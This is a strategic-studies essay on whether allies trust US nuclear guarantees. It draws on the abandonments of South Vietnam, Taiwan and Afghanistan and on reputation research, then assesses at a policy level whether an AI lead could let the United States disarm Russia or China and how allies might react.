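Russia and China called the project "deeply destabilizing" in a joint statement in May 2025. They objected to weapons in space and said the plan ignored the connection between offensive and defensive arms. China's foreign ministry added that it was seriously concerned, while the Kremlin's spokesman called the shield America's own affair and a reason to resume arms control talks. Vladimir Putin had already presented a nuclear-powered cruise missile, an underwater drone and a manoeuvring glide weapon in 2018 as answers to American missile defence, and Russia has since put the glide weapon into service. CBO expects that adversaries may also build more missiles, even if they could already overwhelm the shield. Guetlein's second stage is not due until 2035, so allies are likely to face some of these weapons years before they know whether the shield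 works.

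## Saigon, Taipei and Kabul: whether abandoning one partner weakens other guarantees

Allies also judge a patron by how it treats its other partners. The United States has withdrawn its protection from South Vietnam, which fell in April 1975; Taiwan, whose defence treaty lapsed at the start of 1980; and Afghanistan, whose government collapsed in August 2021. Each withdrawal left American cities about as exposed to nuclear attack as before, so the damage the United States expected from a nuclear war (*D*) hardly changed. Its other allies had to decide whether the withdrawal revealed anything about how much it valued them (*V*).

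| | South Vietnam | Taiwan | Afghanistan |
|---|---|---|---|
| American promise | A president's private assurance of military force | A ratified defence treaty | Training, money and air support, with no duty to fight |
| What ended | Bombing in 1973, then much of the military aid | The treaty and the last small garrison | Troops, contractors and air support |
| What followed | Conquest by North Vietnam | No attack | Victory for the Taliban |

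### South Vietnam and the South Korean bomb

Lyndon Johnson, who sent the first American combat units to South Vietnam in 1965, believed that every other American guarantee depended on the war. Iain Henry's *What Allies Want* (2020) quotes his warning that after a defeat no nation could "ever again have the same confidence" in American protection. In a March 1965 memorandum, John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defence, attributed 70% of the American aim to avoiding a humiliating defeat that would damage the country's reputation as a guarantor, and 10% to helping the South Vietnamese to a better life.

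By 1973 the American commitment to South Vietnam rested on a secret promise. Richard Nixon wanted President Nguyen Van Thieu to accept a peace settlement that left North Vietnamese troops in the South. In his *Letter from President Nixon to President Nguyen Van Thieu* that January, he promised to "respond with full force" if the North broke the agreement. Congress had not approved the promise, and few members knew about it. That summer Congress banned American combat in Indochina, and in April 1975, with the North Vietnamese army closing on Saigon, it did not approve Gerald Ford's request for emergency military aid.

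Johnson's prediction was wrong about Western Europe. No European member of NATO had sent troops to Vietnam, and when the Americans left, according to the political scientists Krebs and Spindel, the allies "cheered, not so quietly". They expected the United States to have more money and attention for defending Europe. But the Philippines and Thailand, which were nearer the war, both opened relations with China within about two months of Saigon's fall, and Thailand told American forces to leave. Nixon's visit to Beijing in 1972 had already made it easier for governments to turn towards China.

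North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung, went to Beijing as Saigon was falling and talked publicly about reunifying Korea by war. China did not encourage him, and he did not attack. More than 300,000 South Koreans had served in the Vietnam War, and their country's dictator, Park Chung-hee, was secretly trying to build a nuclear bomb. The Wilson Center's *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976* describes a report that he had told his scientists to have nuclear weapons by 1977.

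Park Chung Hee started South Korea's nuclear weapons programme before Saigon fell in April 1975. The Diplomat's *South Korea's First Attempt at Going Nuclear* (2023) dates it to 1972. According to the CIA's account in Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*, Park authorised work on nuclear weapons technology in late 1974. He already had a more direct reason, because Nixon had withdrawn about 20,000 American troops from South Korea in 1971 over his objections. The fall of Saigon may have made Park more anxious, but in June 1975 he told an American journalist that South Korea would develop nuclear weapons if it lost its own protection under the American nuclear umbrella.

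The United States stopped Park Chung Hee's nuclear weapons programme by threatening to withdraw its guarantee to South Korea if he continued. History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions* describes how Canada and France helped Washington keep South Korea from buying a plant that could have extracted plutonium. Park broke off talks with France in January 1976 and suspended the weapons programme that December. The threat could not have worked if he had thought American protection was worthless after the fall of Saigon.

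Jimmy Carter then announced that he would withdraw American ground troops from South Korea, a plan he shelved in 1979. Henry notes that the plan did more than anything else to push Japan into closer security cooperation with Seoul. Japan's own treaty had not changed, so its response is better evidence than South Korea's nuclear weapons programme that allies react to how a guarantor treats other allies. But South Korea's defence directly affected Japan's own.

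### The end of the treaty with Taiwan

The United States signed a mutual defence treaty with Taiwan in December 1954, when it still recognised the government in Taipei as the government of all China. On 15 December 1978 Carter announced he would recognise Beijing instead, and gave the one year's notice the treaty required. Taiwan's president, Chiang Ching-kuo, learned of the decision only hours before the public. The last few hundred American troops left in 1979.

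In April 1979, Congress partly replaced the defense treaty that Carter had decided to end. The Taiwan Relations Act provides for the sale of defensive weapons to Taiwan and says the United States will maintain the capacity to resist an attack on it, but does not oblige a president to fight. This gave Taiwan less than the treaty had, but more than South Vietnam had been left with.

Most American allies had recognised Beijing years before, Japan in 1972, and could hardly call Carter disloyal for following them. NATO also stood to gain, because a China that leaned towards Washington would tie down Soviet divisions in Asia. China stopped shelling the islands that Taiwan held near its coast on the day American recognition took effect, and seven weeks later it invaded Vietnam. It wanted American help against the Soviet Union, which gave it a good reason to leave Taiwan alone even after America's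 defence treaty with Taiwan ended.

Taiwan's nuclear work also began long before its abandonment. Its government became interested in a bomb after China's first nuclear test in 1964, and bought a research reactor from Canada that could produce plutonium. American pressure ended the most suspicious work in 1976 and 1977, while the treaty was still in force. Taiwan resumed some of it in the 1980s, until a senior scientist, Chang Hsien-yi, fled to the United States in January 1988 and the Americans forced the programme to close. The revival fits the view that losing a guarantee makes a government want a bomb, but it does not show whether other countries' guarantees lost value, because Taiwan was itself the country abandoned.

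### Afghanistan

The United States had promised Afghanistan much less. Air University's *Emerging Myths about the Afghanistan War* contrasts American support for the Afghan army with the US treaty with the Philippines, and finds that the United States had no obligation to defend the Afghan government after the withdrawal. In February 2020 Donald Trump's administration agreed with the Taliban to remove all American troops by the following spring. Joe Biden postponed the withdrawal but went ahead with it, and Kabul fell on 15 August 2021, while the last troops were still leaving.

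The fall of Kabul appalled European politicians. Heritage Foundation's *Joe Biden's Afghanistan Collapse Tanked Transatlantic Relations*, a partisan commentary, quotes Chancellor Angela Merkel calling it "bitter, dramatic and terrifying". Carnegie Endowment (2021) reported that members of Britain's governing party argued in Parliament for depending less on the United States. Much of the anger was about the lack of consultation, since European troops had served in Afghanistan for twenty years. The Christian Science Monitor's *Ignored in Afghanistan pullout, NATO allies fear 'America First'* described a different worry, that American protection might now depend on elections in which the allies could not vote.

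Specialists were calmer. In *After Kabul, a Tipping Point for Europeans?* (Biscop, Bucar and colleagues, 2021), contributors scored from 0 to 5 how far the events of summer 2021, including a submarine deal with Australia that had cost France a large contract, would transform transatlantic relations in the long term. Most of the 13 contributors gave scores between 2 and 3. One of them, the American scholar Joseph Nye, observed that Asian allies had not joined the European complaints because they welcomed an American shift towards Asia.

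The best measure of foreign opinion comes from Gallup surveys that happened to be under way in 24 countries when Kabul fell. In *Foreign Policy Failures and Global Attitudes Towards Great Powers*, Myrick and Marble (2026) compared people interviewed in the 30 days before 15 August with people interviewed in the 30 days after, 17,258 in all. After adjusting for country, existing trends, age, gender and education, they estimated that approval of American leadership fell by 4.7 percentage points. Biden's arrival in office had raised it by about 12 points. Approval of Russian and Chinese leadership did not rise after Kabul fell.

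But Gallup asked whether people approved of the job American leaders were doing, not whether they expected the United States to defend anyone. A Lithuanian could be disgusted by the scenes at Kabul airport and still expect American help against Russia. Only three of the countries, Lithuania, North Macedonia and Turkey, belonged to NATO, and none was an American treaty ally in East Asia.

Some American politicians blame the withdrawal from Afghanistan for Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The withdrawal may have encouraged Vladimir Putin, but he had seized Crimea in 2014 and massed troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021, months before Kabul fell. Finland and Sweden still wanted an American guarantee after the withdrawal, and they applied to join NATO in May 2022.

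### How observers might learn from a retreat

Thomas Schelling made the classic argument for Johnson's fear in *Arms and Influence* (1966). He argued that a state's commitments are interdependent, because a rival learns from its conduct in one dispute what to expect in the next. Few distant places are worth a major war in themselves, but a state that gives one up may lose its reputation for resolve, which is others' belief that it will risk war to get what it wants. According to H-Diplo/ISSF's *Article Review 112*, Glenn Snyder made a similar argument about allies in 1961, reasoning that they would be more confident of a patron's willingness to fight for them if it would fight even for places of trivial importance.

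In 1996 Jonathan Mercer, an American political scientist, used psychology to argue against the idea that abandoning one partner weakens other guarantees. He thought people attribute behaviour they dislike to the other side's character, and behaviour they like to its circumstances. An ally that wants the patron to stand firm and an adversary that wants it to yield will therefore explain the same act differently.

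| Observer | Why the patron stood by a partner | Why it abandoned a partner |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | Circumstances | Character |
| Adversary | Character | Circumstances |

A patron that fought for one partner would therefore gain no credit with its other allies. If it abandoned one, the others might blame it, but Mercer did not think they would always expect the same treatment as a result. An adversary would not expect another retreat because of the first.

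Daryl Press went further in *Calculating Credibility* (2005). He argued that leaders in a crisis judge a threat by whether the other side has the power to carry it out and enough at stake to do so, and pay little attention to its past behavior. In the long dispute over Berlin, one of his cases, Khrushchev repeatedly set deadlines and then let them pass. American and British officials still took his threats more seriously as Soviet nuclear forces grew.

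Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, think that critics such as Press miss the effects of reputation because they look for them in the records of crises. A government that backs down shows that it cares little about the issue, and others then revise their estimate of its interests. In a later crisis, leaders may discuss those interests without mentioning the earlier retreat. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister had concluded from Suez and Rhodesia that Britain would not fight over a colonial question. A historian who read only the records of the Falklands crisis would find little trace of that reasoning.

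### What two centuries of disputes show

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo tested their argument on 2,332 military disputes between 1816 and 2001. They counted a country as having a bad reputation if it yielded without using force, and a good one if it fought and won. Each kind of reputation faded evenly to nothing over ten years. They then calculated how likely other countries were to start a dispute with that country, taking account of military strength, distance, alliances, forms of government and how often it got into disputes.

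| What the country did the year before | Change in the chance of a new challenge |
|---|---|
| Yielded | More than doubled |
| Yielded, counting only challenges from countries it had not yielded to | Up about 60% |
| Yielded over territory, counting only new territorial challenges | More than 15 times as high |
| Yielded over something else, counting only new territorial challenges | No statistically significant change |

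Countries without a recent victory were 50% more likely to face a challenge than those that had fought and won the year before. A bad reputation persisted after a change of leader, so allies may not blame a retreat only on the previous president, as a new one might hope.

These effects are large but hard to apply to guarantees. The study tests whether a country that backs down becomes a target itself, while an ally wants to know whether an adversary will now attack it. The main test also leaves out the kind of retreat that worried Johnson. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo did not count fighting and losing as a sign of weak resolve, since a country that bears heavy losses before giving up may look determined. The United States fought for years in Vietnam and for twenty in Afghanistan, so neither withdrawal would count. The end of the Taiwan treaty would not count either, because it was not a military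 dispute.

Some unmeasured weakness may also lead countries both to yield and to attract challengers. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo still found a link between yielding and later challenges when they compared each pair of countries only with itself over time. That comparison rules out permanent weaknesses as the explanation, but not temporary ones.

The two sides now disagree less than their books suggest. A critic who replied to Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo in War on the Rocks accepted that a state's record probably influences its adversaries, but denied that the United States must intervene in one country to coerce another. *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security*, a 2021 review by Robert Jervis, Yarhi-Milo and Don Casler, describes scholars as moving towards agreement that reputation matters and concentrating on when it does.

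### What allies want from a patron

The usual versions of these theories all assume that an ally wants its patron to stand by other partners. Henry disputes this. He thinks an ally wants a reliable patron, meaning one that shares its view of which interests matter most and how to pursue them. A patron can be unreliable because it is too timid and might abandon the ally, or because it is too aggressive and might drag the ally into a war. An ally that fears being dragged into a war can therefore be alarmed when its patron stands by another partner.

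Henry tested the idea on the crisis that began in September 1954, when China shelled Quemoy, a small Taiwanese-held island near the mainland. Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, feared that giving up such islands would wreck their alliances in Asia. Henry examined the diplomatic records of seven allies. South Korea and the Philippines wanted the United States to stand firm. The other five, including Britain, Japan and New Zealand, were more afraid of a war with China and wanted Taiwan's forces to leave the islands. Britain supported a diplomatic initiative partly to restrain Washington. The five were relieved when Eisenhower eventually dropped a promise to guarantee Quemoy publicly and tried to persuade Taiwan's government to withdraw.

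Henry admits that Mercer's theory explains South Korea and the Philippines well. Both saw the refusal to defend the islands as a bad sign but took no comfort from the new treaty with Taiwan or from American nuclear threats against China. The crisis is also a mild test of abandonment, because Eisenhower never offered to give up Taiwan itself, and the five allies might have felt differently if he had.

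More recent evidence supports Henry's main point. D. G. Kim, Joshua Byun and Jiyoung Ko ran survey experiments in the United States, South Korea and China in early 2022, reminding some respondents of the withdrawal from Afghanistan. According to a summary on Good Authority, a political science website, Americans who got the reminder thought that foreigners would have slightly less confidence in American support, but the reminder made no detectable difference to what South Koreans or Chinese thought. When it came with the suggestion that leaving Afghanistan would free forces for East Asia, South Koreans and Chinese both became more confident that the United States would keep its promises there. The experiments surveyed members of the public, not generals or ministers, and Afghanistan was never a treaty ally.

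Allies seem to react more strongly to how a patron treats them than to how it treats others. DW's *Only 1 in 10 Europeans see US as an ally* (2026) reports a June 2026 poll in which 11% of Europeans regarded the United States as an ally, after more than a year of disputes with Trump over Europe's own security. Pew Research Center's *How South Koreans view their relationship with the U.S* reports that President Lee Jae Myung renewed his call for military independence after Trump ordered cuts to joint exercises in South Korea.

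### A patron whose power is growing

The United States lost standing over Vietnam and Afghanistan partly because it looked weak. A patron with a decisive AI lead would look strong, and on Press's account its threats would become more believable regardless of its past actions. But the Soviet threats in his Berlin case concerned a city in the middle of East Germany, where nobody doubted Moscow's interest. An ally would have to judge whether its patron still had an interest in protecting it after gaining the AI lead.

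A guarantor's past loyalty would not show whether it would still defend its allies once an AI lead had made it safe. In 1961 Kennedy reminded de Gaulle that the United States had gone to war for South Korea without hesitating. But that was in 1950, when Soviet weapons could barely reach American territory and Washington saw every communist advance as a danger to itself. A safer guarantor might see fewer such dangers. After the fall of Kabul, a commentary for the Lowy Institute, an Australian research group, argued that oceans, friendly neighbours and a huge nuclear arsenal already kept American territory safe from China. It added that China did not threaten the American economy either, because trade and investment in Asia would continue even if American forces left. An AI lead would strengthen that argument, except where the guarantor still needed something an ally had, such as Taiwan's chip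 factories.

The critical-risk formula from the first section suggests that a patron's conduct would also be easier to interpret after it gains the lead. A patron stands firm if the risk of nuclear war is below *V*/*D*. If a crisis over some partner carries a 2% risk, observers who know roughly how much damage the patron would suffer can infer from its choice whether *V* is above or below about 2% of that damage.

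| | *D* | If it retreats, the partner is worth | If it stands firm, the partner is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lead | 1,000 | Less than 20 | More than 20 |
| After the lead | 100 | Less than 2 | More than 2 |

A decisive AI lead makes abandoning a partner more damaging to the patron's other guarantees. Before gaining the lead, the patron might retreat even if it valued the partner highly, because the danger was so great. With the lead, it could no longer cite that danger, and other allies could conclude that it cared very little about the partner. Standing firm would also be weaker evidence that it valued the partner, since a patron facing little risk would do so even for a partner of minor value. This assumes that observers know about the lead. If it were secret, like the Navy's methods for tracking Soviet submarines, they would interpret a retreat as they did before.

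Allies would still treat an abandonment as evidence only about the partner involved, unless they thought their own position was similar. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found that lessons carry over best between similar disputes, so allies would probably give more weight to the first crisis after the guarantor gained its AI lead than to decades of earlier conduct. South Koreans in the 2022 experiment could also believe that leaving Afghanistan freed American forces to protect them, but that explanation depends on military resources being scarce. If AI had made weapons plentiful, a guarantor would not need to drop one partner to protect another, and allies would be more likely to suspect that it had lost interest in partners generally.

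Standing firm for one ally could also damage relations with others. Sohn (2026), in *Redesigning Extended Deterrence in the Third Nuclear Age*, worries that American nuclear restraint in Europe would make South Korea and Japan doubt their own guarantees, but adds that a strong nuclear response in Asia could alarm Europeans. A patron with little to fear from a war would be more likely to alarm them. In 1955 Eisenhower gave way partly because defending Quemoy was damaging alliances he valued more than the island. A patron that no longer needed those alliances would have less reason to heed its allies' objections.

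## A disarming strike aided by AI on Russia or China

A guarantor with a decisive AI lead might be able to destroy its adversary's nuclear weapons before anyone could launch them. Carl Kaysen's 1961 plan for such a strike had only 88 aiming points, all fixed airfields or missile sites. Russia and China now also keep missiles on submarines and lorries, and either could devastate the United States after absorbing an American attack. Researchers disagree about whether AI will change that.

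Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold for the country that leads in AI, and bring a disarming strike within its reach. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment think the ability to retaliate will probably survive. They made their case in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 and at greater length in a March 2026 interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast.

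### Whether AI could make it affordable

Pimpale thinks high costs have protected nuclear arsenals more than physical limits have. Missiles, satellites and interceptors are expensive largely because engineers spend years designing, testing and documenting them, and AI could do most of that work. He cites the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which put between 28% and 48% of their spending into research and development and another 21% or 22% into finance, legal work and administration. The remaining 31% to 51% goes to building and launching rockets.

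These figures alone support less than a tenfold saving. If AI did all the research and administration for free, the companies would still spend 31% to 51% of what they spend now, a two- to threefold saving. To get down to a tenth, they would also have to cut building and launch costs by roughly 70% to 80%. Pimpale thinks much of that cost is also engineering, included in the price of components. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can sell for more than $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. But he attributes the high price partly to small production runs, and a government could lower it without AI by ordering thousands of satellites.

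His example of how AI could reverse the cost-exchange ratio assumes an even larger saving. He supposes that an interceptor costs $10 million, the missile it stops costs $1 million, and the interceptor's price then falls a hundredfold, to $100,000. A tenfold cut would only make the two prices equal. On the Congressional Budget Office's figures for Golden Dome, a tenfold cut would still leave interceptors in orbit far more expensive than the missiles they stop.

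On the other hand, Pimpale may be too cautious about when AI will be able to do the work. He expects that in the early 2030s models will complete tasks lasting several days. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that public models could already succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. Pimpale uses a stricter standard of 80% success. But he accepts that once AI has automated the research, progress will depend on how quickly people can run physical experiments such as test flights, which better models do little to speed up.

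### Submarines

Missile submarines are the hardest targets. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly have to listen for them. The newest are so quiet that a British and a French submarine collided in the Atlantic in 2009. Winter-Levy says one submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed a single boat could lose most of what it had hoped to gain.

Pimpale suggests looking for submarines from space. In some conditions, radar satellites can detect the wake that a moving submarine leaves on the surface, and satellites with lasers might detect a submarine as deep as 200 metres in clear weather. Satellites would see each submarine only briefly, so underwater drones would have to follow it after a satellite found it. AI could steer the drones. It could also combine readings from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites, and pick out signals too faint for a human analyst to notice.

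Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, expects missile submarines to remain reliable for retaliation for at least 20 years. One of his reasons is that a detector sensitive enough to pick up a very quiet submarine will also react to background noise. Searching a large area means deciding thousands or millions of times an hour whether a signal is real, so even a tiny error rate would swamp the searchers with false alarms. A better algorithm improves the trade-off between sensitivity and false alarms but cannot eliminate it.

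A moving submarine can also move into water that the searcher has already covered. The standard formula for a random search gives the chance of finding it as 1 − e^(−*n*), where *n* is the area searched divided by the size of the patrol zone. Searching an area equal to the whole zone gives a 63% chance, and searching three times that area gives 95%. If five submarines are at sea and the searcher has a 95% chance of finding each, it has only a 77% chance of finding all five. It must then track every one until it attacks.

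The size of the ocean, which Stefanick and Winter-Levy both emphasise, protects Russian and Chinese submarines much less than American ones. Stefanick calculates that it would take about 100,000 drones to follow American submarines across 10 million square kilometres of open ocean, because each drone would have to be within about 10 kilometres of the next to hand over the pursuit. American submarines can hide in the Atlantic and Pacific, while Russian and Chinese ones are easier to detect and mostly stay close to home, in waters such as the Barents Sea, the Sea of Okhotsk and the South China Sea.

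Russian and Chinese missile submarines rely mainly on the forces around them for protection. In the guarded waters that strategists call bastions, an American submarine or drone would face mines, patrol aircraft, seabed sensors and attack submarines. The defender's drones could recharge nearby, while American drones would arrive from far away with little energy left. Stefanick cites a Chinese study in which a large drone with an improved power source could travel about 2,800 kilometres at 9 kilometres an hour, or for roughly 12 days. The American attack submarine fleet has also shrunk, from 96 in 1985 to 50 in 2022.

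Most recent work supports Stefanick. In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez (2026) examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. He found that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without sending out a signal, would improve detection, and only gradually. He thinks a real threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues (2020), a group based at the Australian National University, were less confident, and warned in *Transparent Oceans?* that keeping such submarines hidden might become impossible. Winter-Levy concedes that AI might invent a detection method nobody has thought of, and forecasts like Sanchez's cannot rule that out because they cover only known technologies.

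### Mobile launchers

The United States has hunted mobile missiles before, with poor results. During the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft made about 1,500 strikes in 43 days against Iraq's Scud launchers. Aircrews reported destroying about eighty, according to Loss, and special forces claimed about twenty more. Investigators later could not confirm that the aircraft had destroyed any. Most of the targets the crews hit seemed to be decoys, tanker lorries and other vehicles that looked like launchers on their sensors.

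AI could be much better at finding mobile missile launchers than at finding submarines. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. China also parades its launchers through Beijing, which provides pictures to train an image-recognition system. Most published studies assume that an attacker who knows roughly where a launcher is would bombard the whole area with nuclear warheads, so narrowing that area would reduce the number of warheads needed for each launcher.

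A launcher that drives out of sight at 60 kilometres an hour could be up to 10 kilometres away after ten minutes, somewhere within an area of about 310 square kilometres. After twenty minutes the area is four times as large. More frequent satellite passes would reduce the area, but the defender could enlarge it by driving faster, which would cause more accidents.

Many of the defender's other countermeasures are just as simple. Crews can hang netting over roads, hide in tunnels, build decoys and move when satellites are badly placed to see them. In a war they could also attack the satellites. MacDonald (2023), in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, criticised earlier scholars for assuming that crews would operate their missiles badly. He modelled an attacker combining several kinds of sensor, including orbital radar, and found that simple changes in how crews operate could easily protect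 the missiles. Newer countermeasures, some already in use, could keep them safe into the near future.

Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, doubted that a proposed American radar system could continuously track China's DF-31 missile, but thought some launchers might still be destroyed because the American arsenal was so large. An attacker with enough warheads does not need to locate its targets as precisely.

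Pimpale's longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, avoids much of this problem by assuming a surprise attack in peacetime. Russia and China normally keep their mobile launchers in garrison and only a few submarines at sea, so an attacker would know where nearly everything was. But an ally needs the guarantee in a crisis, when the adversary has had time to disperse its launchers and send more submarines out. A president defending Estonia or Japan would therefore have to find these dispersed forces, unless he was willing to attack before a crisis began. Few allies would want to depend on a guarantor willing to do that.

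### Silos, command networks and surviving missiles

Attackers already know where the silos are, but destroying one takes almost a direct hit. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, two American political scientists, argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that greater accuracy was undoing the protection of hardened silos, just as better sensors were undoing concealment. Loss reports that they thought small nuclear weapons could already destroy targets that had once required very large ones, and that conventional weapons might eventually destroy many of these targets. Pimpale adds that a strike with small warheads might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. If so, a president might be more willing to order it, and an adversary more likely to believe that he would.

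A government can avoid losing its missiles to an accurate strike by launching them when sensors detect the attack, before any warhead lands. This policy is called launch on warning. Pimpale thinks that missiles from submarines close to the coast could arrive in about ten minutes, while leaders would need at least fifteen to assess the warning and give an order. Russia or China could respond by deciding faster or by letting lower-ranking officers decide, but either would raise the risk of launching on a false alarm.

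An attacker might also try to block the order to retaliate. Winter-Levy thinks an AI-aided cyberattack is the most plausible way to do this and the hardest to judge, but more likely to delay retaliation than to stop it. Governments maintain several separate networks for sending the order, and some command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit. Some countries have prepared to retaliate without new orders. British submarine commanders carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, and during the Cold War the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system to trigger retaliation if an attack destroyed its leadership. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) think more countries might build such systems if AI threatened their arsenals, and that this would be extraordinarily dangerous.

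Finally, the attacker would need a defense against the missiles that survived its strike. Pimpale counts 44 American interceptors today, each with about a 55% chance of hitting its target, and considers adding about 100,000 in orbit. At a tenth of the Congressional Budget Office's estimated price, these would cost $220 billion, or about $44 billion a year if each lasted five years. The United States could afford that. The office also estimates that covering each missile takes 780 interceptors in orbit, so 100,000 could engage nearly 130 missiles launched together from one area. They might not stop a full Russian attack, but they could stop one made with only the surviving missiles, except for weapons that fly low or travel underwater.

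### How many launchers would survive

Suppose an attacker has the same chance, *p*, of destroying each of an adversary's 100 launchers. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying them all is *p*¹⁰⁰.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survive |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | 99% |

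If an attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, it will probably miss at least one. To be 99% sure of destroying them all, it would have to reduce its chance of missing each launcher to about one in ten thousand.

Limiting damage is much easier than disarming an adversary completely. An attacker with a 90% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers would almost certainly fail to destroy them all, but only about 10 would be left to retaliate. If the damage fell in proportion, the patron's critical risk would rise tenfold. Thatcher's arithmetic about the Strategic Defense Initiative suggests a smaller gain, and the patron would get it only by striking first.

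Missile defence can make up for a less effective strike. If the strike destroys each launcher with a probability of 99%, each launcher carries one missile, and missile defence stops 90% of the remaining missiles, the chance that none gets through is 90%. A 99.9% strike without missile defence gives the same chance. Pimpale therefore thinks missile defence is what makes the whole plan viable.

The assumption of independence is doubtful, because one mistake could affect many launchers at once. For example, an adversary might have a kind of shelter that the attacker's AI had never encountered. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the plan works as designed, destroying each launcher with a probability of 99.9%, and a 5% chance that the adversary has a trick that saves 20 of them. On average about one launcher survives, as in the table's second row. The chance of destroying every launcher rises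 from 37% to about 86%, but there is also a 5% chance that at least 20 survive, which would be practically impossible if the outcomes were independent. A president who saw only the average could not tell these two cases apart.

How effective a disarming strike has to be also depends on what leaders expect if they don't strike. Loss suggests that a capability too weak for a deliberate disarming attack might seem "good enough" to leaders who believed that an enemy nuclear attack was imminent. They might strike first if doing so would leave ten enemy launchers instead of a hundred about to fire. A president who had never thought a disarming strike was safe could face that choice if a war over an ally were going badly.

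### Deception, testing and sudden progress

Pimpale expects the defender to respond but thinks the side with better AI will adapt faster. Winter-Levy and Lalwani reply that the defender does not have to match the attacker's technology, because netting and decoys are cheap. The attacker has to defeat every countermeasure at once, because the defender can still retaliate if one of them protects a few launchers.

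Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, strengthens the case for the defender. Lalwani cites his argument that AI could help armies deceive as well as detect, for instance by working out how best to mislead an enemy's sensors. Geist also argues that some problems in a disarming strike may be too hard for even extremely advanced AI to compute, though Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, likewise note that the technologies that could expose nuclear forces could also protect them, by providing new means of deception and better communications and warning.

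The attacker cannot rehearse the whole operation. Winter-Levy points out that the attacker could not test its cyberattacks on the real command networks, because the attempt might look like the start of a war. A model of those networks would be only as good as the attacker's intelligence about them. The attacker could test parts of the plan, for example by sending an attack submarine to check whether a missile submarine is where the AI predicts. But a careful adversary would save its best decoys for wartime, so even years of accurate tracking might give a president too much confidence.

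Leaders may also be unwilling to use such a capability. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that reported finding all of China's nuclear weapons and, if so, would be certain enough to order an attack. Winter-Levy adds that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union during the American nuclear monopoly, partly for ethical and political reasons. But the United States had very few bombs for much of that time, which weakens the precedent.

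Both make an exception for a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from below human ability to far above it within weeks or months. The outcome would then depend on whether the leading country can turn its AI into military advantage faster than the others can adapt. Armed forces would still need time to test new systems and change their plans. But the United States could quickly get more out of images and signals it was already collecting, and China might not know of the change. A network of underwater sensors or orbiting interceptors would be much easier to notice, and would give China years to respond.

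### How far ahead the United States is

The American lead over China in AI is currently short. When Pimpale wrote, he put it at about seven months. On 3 December 2026 the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the best downloadable Chinese model about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October that downloadable models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. These comparisons leave out models that companies have not released, so they do not measure the gap between what the two governments could use.

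Pimpale thinks it would take two to five years to turn a sufficient lead into a usable disarming capability. If the United States led by three to seven months, China would have equally good AI while the United States was still building its satellites, and could use it to design countermeasures. The lead might widen if AI speeds up its own development, as Pimpale expects. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that the leading country might have to be far ahead to dominate its rivals, and that a rival can catch up by stealing a model or by training its own on the leader's outputs. If neither worked, the rival might sabotage or attack the leader's data centres.

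By contrast, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), of the American nuclear weapons laboratory Los Alamos, warn in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that an AI lead of several months could give a country a massive strategic advantage. Their claim seems most plausible for cyberattacks and data analysis, which need little new hardware. It is much less plausible for submarines, launchers and missile defence, where the attacker would have to build and deploy thousands of machines.

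Russia has almost no AI industry, so the American lead over it is longer than the lead over China. Pimpale expects Russia to rely on downloadable models several years behind the best. But if such models stay only a few months behind, Russia could use them to plan better decoys, though it would still lack the chips to run them on a large scale.

The Pentagon does not seem to be rushing to turn its lead in AI into a nuclear one. According to *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026), adding AI to nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" to using it for planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Better intelligence analysis could eventually help find launchers, but nobody has shown that the United States could disarm Russia or China today.

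### Whether allies would find it reassuring

Supporters of damage limitation think a believable guarantee depends mainly on it. Goldstein and Salib explain that the United States could not credibly threaten Russia with nuclear weapons over Ukraine because Americans did not care enough about the outcome to risk a Russian counterstrike. If AI made that counterstrike small, the same degree of interest might make the threat credible. The adversary would only have to suspect that the United States could limit the damage, so even an uncertain capability might help.

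The policy is also supposed to protect allies directly. The Pentagon's 2018 review of nuclear policy, in a passage Loss quotes, describes limiting damage to "the United States, allies, and partners". It claims this could make a significant difference against regional adversaries, which have far fewer missiles than Russia or China.

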